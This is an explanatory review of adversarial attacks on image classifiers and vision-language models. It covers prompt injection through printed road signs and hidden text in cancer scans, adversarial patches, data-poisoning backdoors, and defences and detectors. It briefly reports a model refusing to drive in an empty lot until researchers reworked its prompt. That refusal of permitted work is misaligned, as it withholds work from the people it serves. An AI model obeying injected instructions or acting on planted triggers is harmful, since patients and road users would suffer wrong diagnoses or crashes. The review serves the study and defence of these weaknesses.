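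The same attacks were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer. The detectors distinguished altered images from untouched ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 for every attack and every kind of image. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM examples also recognised examples from the three other attacks perfectly.

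This seems to be because these attacks disturb the whole image. They shifted the network's attention from the diseased area to irrelevant regions, and its internal values then looked unlike those for any normal image.

An attacker who expects such a detector can try to remove this clue. Li and colleagues' method outlines the diseased area, changes only the pixels inside it and tries to preserve the local texture. They report that their altered images are less conspicuous than those of earlier attacks and transfer better to other models. A detector might still catch them, because a change that people overlook can be detectable inside a network. *Comparing Detection Schemes* found that detectors for cancer images performed well overall but missed some of the altered images.

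### Where the figures for ε = 0.004 come from

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) repeat an often-cited result in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. An attack that changes each pixel by at most ε = 0.004, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, reduces a classifier's accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on brain MRI. This limit is about one step in 255, the same as in Ma and colleagues' table.

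The figures come from *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), in which Joel, Umrao and colleagues at the Yale School of Medicine trained a standard network to decide whether a lesion was cancerous. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI, and kept a third of each set for testing. They attacked the network with PGD, using its weights. The last column shows the results after adversarial training.

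| Images | No attack | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.002, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| Mammogram | 76.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 63.4% |
| MRI | 93.6% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 87.2% |

The accuracies at ε = 0.004 misleadingly make MRI look like the most fragile kind of scan. In each row, the accuracy without an attack and the accuracy at 0.004 add up to about 100%. This happens when an attack reverses nearly every answer, making right answers wrong and wrong answers right. The attack program probably pushed each image away from the network's own answer, not from the true diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis would leave the network's mistakes alone, and accuracy would fall to about zero, as it did in Ma and colleagues' study.

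The 6.4% for MRI therefore reflects how few mistakes the network made to begin with. If anything, the MRI network was the hardest of the three to fool. At ε = 0.002, roughly a fifth of its answers stayed the same, compared with fewer than one in ten for the other two.

Joel and colleagues also attacked networks trained on non-medical images. At ε = 0.004, these networks still correctly classified 71.9% of CIFAR-10's small photographs and 99.0% of handwritten digits. This supports Ma and colleagues' finding that medical classifiers are easier to attack. But two of the three medical networks classified only about three-quarters of images correctly without an attack, so they poorly represent systems that match or outperform radiologists.

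Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy lost at ε = 0.002 but helped less against larger changes. The benefit may not be general, since Joel and colleagues cite a study by Hirano and others in which adversarial training mostly failed to help with skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

The attack can also help identify images that the network is more likely to misread even without an attack. When the researchers set aside the 20% of test images whose classification changed most easily, the network's accuracy on the rest rose by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist.

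### One pattern against seven pathology models

A pathology foundation model is a large network that its developers train on huge numbers of tissue images. Other developers use it to convert image tiles into lists of numbers, called features, and train a small classifier on these. PRET, the few-shot cancer classifier, builds on such a network. Many products could rely on the same few foundation models, so a weakness in one model could affect many of those products.

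Wang and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would spoil the features of any tile. If *h*(*x*) is the list of features for a tile *x*, the attack program searches for a pattern *p* that solves

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+p)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x+p)\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the features before and after the change, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attack makes the features useless, so any classifier that depends on them fails, but it doesn't aim at a particular wrong diagnosis.

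The limit was 20 steps out of 255, about 8% of the brightness range and 20 times the limit in Ma and colleagues' table. Wang and colleagues calculated the pattern from 900 tiles in about 13 minutes on one graphics card, using the weights of the model UNI2-h. They added it to tiles from 50 other patients and had classifiers sort them into nine tissue types. The attack did not use the weights of the six other models, two of which are in the table.

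| Foundation model | Role in the attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Pattern built on its weights | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Not used | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Not used | 96.4% | 48.7% |

The classifier built on UNI2-h was hardly better than guessing among the nine types, which would be right about 11% of the time. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any of the models.

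The pattern also worked on other collections of slides, including tumours from other organs, where accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points depending on the model. It transferred to convolutional networks too, although UNI2-h is a transformer. On a set of lung and colon images, the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional model, fell from 92.8% to 46.9%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers because it contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei. Pathologists rely on the shape and density of nuclei, and all these models learn to detect them. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer when models use the same features. The pattern was less effective on smooth muscle, which has an even texture.

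Patterns that Wang and colleagues made for individual tiles were more powerful, reducing accuracy on those tiles to 0%, but the classifier still got 95% of new tiles right when the patterns were applied to them. An attacker who has a patient's image file can therefore harm that patient more reliably than an attacker can disrupt a whole laboratory.

The attack did much less damage on whole slides than on single tiles. Wang and colleagues added a pattern to every tile of the slides given to SlideChat, a program that answers questions about slides. Across all tasks, its accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though they had built the pattern using the program's own image network. Its accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects treatment, fell further, from 79.3% to 60.6%. They conclude, correctly, that combining many tiles doesn't remove the damage.

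The researchers lined the pattern up with the edges of each tile, but an attacker who alters a whole slide would have to know or guess where the software will cut it into tiles. They describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test in which pathologists looked for the pattern.

Simple defences gave little protection. Blurring the image removed most of the pattern's effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the pattern with the blur in place, accuracy dropped sharply again. Another defence, which adds extra trained inputs called robustness tokens to the model, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and reduced Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

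A separate network trained to recognise the patterns did better. The larger of two versions caught 99.8% of altered tiles and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean ones. A whole slide can contain thousands of tiles, so nearly every clean slide would trigger a few false alarms, and a hospital would have to judge each slide by the share of its tiles flagged. Wang and colleagues did not describe a version of the attack adapted to this detector.

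### A malaria detector on a small device

Portable microscopes with built-in software could bring malaria diagnosis to places with few trained technicians. The software has to run on cheap hardware, so developers compress the network by rounding its weights to 8-bit integers. Hasan and colleagues tested whether this rounding would also weaken attacks. They compressed a transformer called Swin-Tiny from 110 to 28 megabytes, and it still classified about 98% of cell images correctly as infected or uninfected.

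The rounding seemed to help against a single FGSM step, after which the compressed network was right 68% of the time and the uncompressed one 15%. But 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) reduced the compressed network's accuracy to 0%. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, the network gave the opposite of the correct one for every image.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which rounding turns the network's smooth response into small jumps that hide the gradient from a single-step attack but not from one that takes many steps. This doesn't quite fit their written procedure, which calculates both attacks on the uncompressed network, where rounding can't hide the gradient. Perhaps the FGSM changes didn't carry over well to the compressed copy. Either way, FGSM alone was a misleading test, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' resistant network.

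An attack made without the weights was far less successful. Hasan and colleagues built PGD examples on MobileNetV3, a convolutional network, and tested them on the compressed transformer, which still reached 81% accuracy even though the limit was more than three times as large (ε = 0.1). The pathology pattern transferred much better, probably because Wang and colleagues designed it to transfer, whereas Hasan and colleagues didn't design their examples to do so. The 81% is therefore weak evidence that the malaria software would withstand an attacker who lacks the weights.

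The malaria experiment also revealed a problem that can occur without an attacker. A screening program should detect images of anything other than a red blood cell. Hasan and colleagues scored how closely each image resembled the training data and set the threshold to accept 95% of the malaria test cells. At that threshold, the check also accepted 52% of the white blood cells. They call this result excellent, but the program would treat those white blood cells as normal input.

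They also hesitate to recommend strong defences. They imagine a heavily defended model whose accuracy on ordinary images drops from 98% to 92%. In a rural clinic, that would mean missing infections now to protect against an attack that may never happen.

### When the instrument causes the error

In research imaging, the main threat to a classifier is often the instrument. Telescopes add noise, detectors have dead pixels, cosmic rays leave bright spots and compression alters the image. *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) studied how such changes affect networks that sort galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers (colliding galaxies).

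Researchers simulated the galaxy images that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile would produce after one year of observation and after ten, when the images would be less noisy. A network trained on the ten-year images correctly classified 72% of new ten-year images but only 43% of one-year images. Guessing among the three galaxy types would be right about 33% of the time. In a sample that the researchers plotted, the network wrongly labelled 88% of the one-year images as mergers. An astronomer who relied on these labels would greatly overestimate how often galaxies collide.

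To represent compression and detector errors, the researchers used an attack that changes one pixel. A search program tried many positions and colours, kept those that most raised the score of a wrong class, and repeated the process. The attack worked on most images, but it exaggerates the danger of accidental errors. The program searched each 10,000-pixel image for the most harmful change, while a dead pixel or a cosmic ray could affect any pixel. The test shows that most images have a pixel that can be changed to cause an error, but it doesn't show that a random fault is likely to hit that pixel.

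The remedy was domain adaptation, which trains a network to respond to two sets of images in the same way. During training, the network sees clear images with their labels and noisy images without labels. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the network's internal features for clear and noisy images, and *k* is a function that measures how similar two sets of features are, the training error becomes

$$L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(a_i,a_j)+k(b_i,b_j)-k(a_i,b_j)-k(b_i,a_j)\big]$$

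The first term is the usual classification error on the *N* clear images. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, grows when clear images resemble each other, and noisy images resemble each other, more than clear images resemble noisy ones. The network therefore learns to rely on features that survive the noise. The noisy images need no labels, so astronomers could use this method with new observations that nobody has classified.

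Domain adaptation raised accuracy on noisy images from 43% to 66% and on clear ones from 72% to 82%. Accuracy on clear images rose because the method kept the network from overfitting its training images. A smaller network improved less on noisy images, from 48% to 57%, and lost one percentage point on clear ones.

It didn't stop the one-pixel attack, which still changed the classification of 136 out of 150 images. But the attack had to move an image's features about 2.3 times as far, and the search took longer. This suggests that accidental errors would change the classification less often, although the researchers did not measure that directly.

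### A hospital as a shortcut

A network can also fail because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. An X-ray's source could therefore serve as a shortcut, and a network could identify that source more than 99.9% of the time.

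Knowing the hospital is enough to score well on such data. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and has to guess when both come from the same place. Its AUC is therefore about

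$$0.92\times0.80+\tfrac12\,(0.92\times0.20+0.08\times0.80)\approx0.86$$

The detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University, where it could not use the hospital as a clue. A developer who tested it only on X-rays from the original institutions would have overestimated how well it works at other hospitals.

An attacker could also exploit a shortcut like the pneumonia detector's, though no one was attacking that system. Someone who knows which detail a network relies on could add it to an image without having the weights or calculating a perturbation. If the detail is ordinary, such as a marker at the edge of an X-ray, a radiologist would have no reason to object to it.

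Differences between scanners can reduce accuracy even when nobody has identified a shortcut. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on images from one manufacturer or scanning method and tested it on others, its AUC fell by 0.05 on average. The loss is smaller than the pneumonia detector's and PRET's across hospitals.

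### Fabricated images

An attacker can also fabricate the content of an image instead of adding a pattern that only software responds to. If a forger adds a realistic tumour to a healthy patient's scan, a classifier that reports cancer has classified the image correctly, even though the patient is healthy. More careful training on genuine scans would not prevent this error, because the image itself is false.

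*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* used an image-generating network to alter the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The altered images fooled a diagnostic program in 69.1% of the cases that it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists who looked for the alterations spotted between 29% and 71% of them. Judging how useful this skill would be in a clinic also requires knowing how often they suspected genuine mammograms, since a radiologist who distrusts every image would catch every fake. Even so, the range suggests that hospitals can't count on a radiologist to notice altered images.

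Image generators can also produce convincing pictures of galaxies and nebulae. In 2024, Alam and colleagues trained a detector called AstroSpy on about 18,000 genuine NASA images and generated ones. It examines both the picture and its frequency spectrum, which separates coarse detail from fine detail. Generators can leave regular traces in this spectrum. A newer generator may leave different traces, so the detector needs to be retrained often.

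Checking the source can be more reliable than examining the image. Astronomers can go back to the telescope's raw data or observe the same part of the sky again. Pathologists can rescan the glass slide, as Wang and colleagues propose when a detector raises an alarm. If the new scan is clean, someone probably altered the stored file. If it triggers the alarm again, the laboratory can scan a known clean slide to find out whether the fault lies in the scanner or the patient's slide.

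## What changes when the system is built on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text or, when developers connect it to a vehicle, actions. Because the model follows written instructions, an attacker can put instructions where it will see them, such as on a roadside sign or at the edge of a medical scan. This attack is called prompt injection. An altered image can also make an ordinary sign detector or tumour classifier output the wrong label, but those systems don't follow written instructions.

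### Why developers add language

Driving software that learns from recorded examples copes badly with situations that are rare in those examples. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers hope to fill this gap with models that can apply common sense to unfamiliar scenes. A model that can read may also understand road workers' handheld signs, which driverless cars have struggled with.

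These models can also put their reasons into words. DriveLM, a research system, asks a model a series of questions about the views from six cameras, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before asking what the car should do. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before producing a path for the car. In medicine, a single model can interpret many kinds of image, take notes and support decisions, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025).

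Burbano and colleagues describe how such a model combines its inputs:

$$y=f_{\text{language}}\big(f_{\text{vision}}(I),\,f_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

Here *I* is the image, *p* is the prompt (the developers' written instructions) and *y* is the answer. Separate components convert the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together. Words in the image therefore reach the model through the same channel as the developers' instructions.

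The wording of the prompt can change what a model does. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models at driving a real Toyota Corolla. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in an empty parking lot until the researchers reframed the task and reworked the prompt.

### Printed signs that act as commands

Burbano and colleagues tried to make vehicles follow an attacker's printed signs. They call the attack CHAI, for "command hijacking against embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. People had until then understood prompt injection as a purely digital problem, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works. The attacker has black-box access and can't touch the vehicle, but can send images to the same model beforehand. The attacker also knows the developers' prompt, which helps in choosing words the model will respond to.

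Holding up a sign with an order on it often fails to make the model obey. In one scene, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go ahead. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the model chose to drive on.

CHAI therefore searches for an effective sign in two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short commands. A program adds each one to a set of images, checks whether the target model follows it, and reports the result so that the next proposal can improve. This produces a short list of promising phrases. In the second stage, the program searches for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tries a random batch of combinations, keeps the most successful, draws the next batch mostly from similar ones, and repeats. The goal is

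$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^{t}\big]$$

where π is the sign's wording and appearance, *g* places the sign in image *Iᵢ*, and *yᵢᵗ* is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the sign works.

Designing a sign using several images matters because an attacker can't know exactly what the vehicle will see. In the drone-landing task, signs designed for a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new ones. A sign designed for several views succeeded 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new ones.

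The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a second drone had to find a police car, and DriveLM had to choose a driving action. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | New images, no attack | Images used to design the sign | New images with the sign |
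|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Drone tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

Some published figures differ from these. The paper's introduction gives up to 95.5% for tracking, and heise's *Manipulated Road Signs* gives an older figure of 68% for landing.

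The 81.8% for DriveLM is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers put DriveLM's questions to general-purpose models and scored their answers about still photographs, without testing a moving car. InternVL also often chose the attacker's action even without a sign, and the attack raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points on new images.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 26%, and a good phrase in the best colours 73%. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which would make a sign less obvious to some passers-by. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) found similar weaknesses in models for wearable devices, especially when the model had to make a judgement or guide the user.

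The team then printed signs and tested them with a small robotic car. A second robot blocked its way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. These rates are based on the models' responses to images from the car's camera in varied light and positions. They show that the signs still work when printed and filmed, but they don't measure how often a moving car would crash.

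The only closed-loop result came from a simulated drone. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when there was a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

### Patches without words

A driving model that uses language is still vulnerable to adversarial patterns that contain no words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. They designed a patch on a bus shelter to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch on a motorway billboard to make it turn right into a concrete barrier.

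The attack program altered each patch at random and kept the changes that moved the model's answer closer in meaning to the one the attacker wanted. This took about 6,000 queries per patch and didn't use the model's weights. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch.

The researchers describe these experiments as closed-loop, but they scored the model's recommendation in each frame and did not report collisions. The motorway results are also hard to reconcile with their finding that the patches failed beyond about 30 metres. At 85 km/h a car covers the last 30 metres in 1.3 seconds, or two or three sampled frames, yet they report an average of about seven successful frames in a row.

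Burbano and colleagues got much weaker results with a wordless patch on the drone-landing task, using the weights of a model called LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image worked 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. The bus-shelter patch was far smaller, taking up only 5% to 7% of the image's width when the car had to decide. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is a reason for caution until someone tests such patches on a real road.

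Hiding the pedestrian doesn't explain all of the dangerous recommendations. Under attack, LeapVAD's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68%. These add up to 116%, so the output did both in at least 16% of frames.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses needs a patch that transfers. The same team tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), with five runs for each combination of patch, model and scene. These are the success rates at the crossing:

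| Patch designed for | Used on Dolphins | Used on OmniDrive | Used on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The team defines the transfer rate from model *i* to model *j* as

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\text{success rate on } j}{\text{success rate on } i}$$

for a patch designed for *i*, and reports rates of 73% to 91%. By this formula, however, the LeapVAD patch's rate on OmniDrive is 72.1/71.7, or about 101%. The paper's 85% seems to come from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. So the transfer is, if anything, slightly stronger than reported. The team attributes most of it to similarities in how the models process images. Combining the predictions of several models still left the attack with a success rate of 58% to 64%.

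Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, used a substitute model to alter driving videos. On one set of videos, the attack succeeded 84% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, and 46% of the time against Dolphins, a model built for driving. But the study measured success by how much the words in a model's description changed, so a harmless change in wording could count as a success.

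### Attacks while the car is driving

Two studies from 2026 let the attacked model drive through a simulated scene, so that its mistakes could build up. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zeng, He and colleagues made faint changes to one in every ten camera frames given to SimLingo, a driving model that uses language. On ten routes in the CARLA simulator, SimLingo completed every route without the attack and an average of 17% of each route with it. A standard projected gradient descent (PGD) attack reduced average completion to 23%, but its changes were much easier to see.

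This attack needs gradients from the model's vision component, so the attacker must have at least that part of the weights. The attacker must also be able to alter the images inside the car, so placing a sign by the road isn't enough. Each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to calculate, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 93 metres in that time. The researchers suggest printing the patterns instead, but didn't test this.

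The attack also transferred poorly. Changes calculated on SimLingo succeeded 13% of the time against TransFuser, a driving system without a language model, and changes calculated on TransFuser succeeded 47% of the time against SimLingo. These rates are well below those for patches transferred between the three language-based models. A large, visible patch may transfer better than a faint change, and the three models may be more similar to one another than SimLingo is to TransFuser.

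In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo through its text input. They changed capitalization, scrambled words or added wrong characters while keeping the meaning of the text. An attacker with access to the digital text could do this, but similar errors can happen by accident when software transcribes a passenger's speech.

In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, an attack corrupted the text at random each time the model ran. The attack counted as a success if the car strayed substantially further from its correct path than it did with clean text. It succeeded in 72% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, which had extra training. In separate tests on single moments, the rates were only 34% and 12%, even though the attacker could try many corruptions. The two tests measure error differently, but the higher closed-loop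 rates fit the observation in *ICR-Drive* (2026) that misread instructions can compound over time while driving.

Changes in Alpamayo's written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its driving path. The reasoning could change while the car drove normally, or stay much the same while the car drove badly, so someone monitoring the reasoning could miss a dangerous path.

Alpamayo was more resistant to direct orders, and both versions largely ignored clean text that asked for something malicious. A simple program that corrected spelling and removed stray characters made the corrupted text much less effective, although the team didn't test an attack designed to get around it.

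None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

Clusmann and colleagues made 594 prompt-injection attacks on four general-purpose models. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They injected an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the same conversation. Some of the text in the images was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, so a person could easily overlook it.

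A physician then judged whether each answer had missed the cancer. If the model refused to give false information, or said that it was leaving out the disease because of an instruction, the answer counted as harmless. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
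| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues measure the attack's success as the increase in missed cancers, which separates its effect from the models' ordinary mistakes. The models made many ordinary mistakes, even though the researchers had chosen tumours that looked highly suspicious. The models were therefore much weaker than the specialised systems that match or outperform radiologists. Because every image showed cancer, the study couldn't measure false alarms.

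Hiding the text weakened the attack on some models. With low-contrast text, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers, compared with 69% when the text was easy to see. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed hidden text about as often as visible text. Reminding the model to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't protect the other models. A second copy of the model, which was shown the first answer and asked to search the image for malicious content before giving its own, didn't protect them either.

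An attacker needs access only to something the model will read, not to the model itself. Patients often bring scans from other clinics on discs, which an attacker could tamper with, and a malicious browser extension could alter a doctor's prompt before it leaves the hospital.

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (December 2025), Shiroshima and Takemoto tested newer models on 18 images of the same kinds, comparing prompt injection with pixel changes they had calculated on other models.

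| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

MedGemma is a medical model with public weights, and pixel changes calculated directly on those weights succeeded more than 80% of the time. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to prompt injection. That may be right, but comparing one medical model with three general ones can't separate the effect of its training from other differences. Resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to the other. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet almost always withstood the transferred pixel changes but followed nearly half of the injected instructions.

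Neither study tested a diagnostic device that regulators had cleared, and developers have since released newer versions of the general-purpose models.

### Why the model can't simply ignore the text

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command first, with an empty slot for the visitor's text. The database's code works out what the command means before it fills the slot, so no text in the slot can change the command.

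A vision-language model converts the prompt and the image into numbers that the same weights process together, and nothing in that calculation prevents any part of the input from acting as an instruction. Developers can train a model to prioritize their own prompt, but this behavior is learned, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. Clusmann and colleagues expect prompt injection to be a lasting problem because the model processes an injected instruction the same way as any other.

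A diagnostic model never needs to follow instructions that appear in a scan. It may need to read labels, such as a marker for the patient's left side, but developers can state a simple rule that it should treat all such text as information. A driving system can't use that rule because it has to obey some of the text it sees, including temporary signs at roadworks.

Burbano and colleagues consider two remedies and find that both work only in limited settings. A car could follow instructions only from people it can identify, as a smart speaker might with members of a household, but no one can list everyone who may direct traffic on a public street. Developers could also filter out text, but then the car could not respond to a road worker, and that ability is one reason to use a vision-language model.

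The researchers conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. In the test with the robotic car, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

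## Which attacks come through training data, model files or ordinary software?

An attacker who can't find an input that fools a system may be able to change the system itself by corrupting its training data, offering its developers a tampered model file, or breaking into the computers around it. These attacks usually require more access than fooling a system with a printed sign, but the attacker can often choose in advance how the system will fail.

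### Planting a backdoor with 47 X-rays

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) used a public training set of 4,708 small chest X-rays for recognising pneumonia. Tamang added a small bright square to the corner of 1% of them, about 47 images that all showed pneumonia, and changed their labels to "normal".

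A network trained on the altered set classified 98.9% of new pneumonia X-rays as normal when they carried the square, compared with 2.9% for a network trained on clean data. On ordinary X-rays, their accuracy was 86.9% and 86.6%, respectively, so a hospital that tested them only on such images could not tell them apart.

A simplified classifier shows why accuracy stays the same. It reports pneumonia when a score is above zero, and sick patients typically score +1 and healthy ones −1. During training it can learn a weight of −5 for the square. A sick patient's X-ray with the square then scores 1 − 5 = −4, which the classifier reports as normal. The weight adds nothing to the score of an X-ray without the square, so training lowers the error on the 47 altered images without raising it on the other 4,661.

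Heavier poisoning is easier to notice. When Tamang altered 10% of the X-rays, the trigger worked every time, but average accuracy on ordinary images fell to 75.6%.

A larger training set offers little protection against backdoors. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a backdoor takes roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the set contains 10,000 images or a million. This may be because, as in the simplified classifier, ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't correct the trigger's weight. One insider could add a few hundred images over weeks or months.

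### Backdoors in games, driving and medicine

In a game, the trigger can make the program choose a particular move. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) simulates an attacker who edits the records from which a program learns to play Atari video games. The attacker finds moments when the program did well, adds the trigger to the recorded screen, and replaces the move with a different one. The program learns that this move brings good results whenever the trigger appears.

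Altering 0.3% of the recorded steps made programs choose the attacker's move every time they saw the trigger in Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman, with little effect on normal play. In a simplified motorway-merging task, the attack worked only 61.6% of the time, even with 10% of steps altered. The researchers think this is partly because a badly timed merge ends the run at once, which makes the attacker's move harder to teach.

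*BACKDOORL* (2021) used an opponent's own moves as the trigger in two-player contests. The trigger reduced the victim's win rate by between 17% and 37%, and further training weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The paper did not test Go, but a backdoored Go program could presumably work the same way, playing well until its opponent made a certain sequence of legal moves. Unlike the researchers who found the cyclic attack on KataGo, the attacker would know the winning sequence from the start.

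*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack triggered by two traffic cones close together, one upright and one fallen, chosen because they would look normal at the roadside. The researchers added the cones to as many as 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lane lines in those images to bend the wrong way. They then trained four kinds of lane detector on the altered dataset.

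When the cones were in view, the backdoored detectors' predicted direction was wrong by 18.5° to 25.7° on average, compared with 0.8° to 3.1° for detectors trained on clean data. A 20° error over 10 metres moves a car about 3.4 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane. Without the cones, the backdoored detectors were as accurate as the clean ones. Han and colleagues give a success rate of about 96%, but they give their detailed results as angles. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle turned left instead of right and hit roadside trees.

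Other triggers and effects are possible:

- *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used a patch of mud as well as cones, and tried the cones in four real driving scenes.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections, like those on a windscreen. The trigger made a model begin its answer with a long, irrelevant passage, which would delay a car's reaction. They poisoned 10% of the training images, yet the trigger worked at most 46% of the time and for some reflections hardly ever.
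- Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a model that predicts the next few video frames for a driving system. After they poisoned 5% of its training clips, the model left an oncoming delivery rider in yellow out of its forecast, and the system planned to drive on, in 86.2% of cases. The rate was 12.5% without poisoning. They didn't test whether a moving car would hit the rider.

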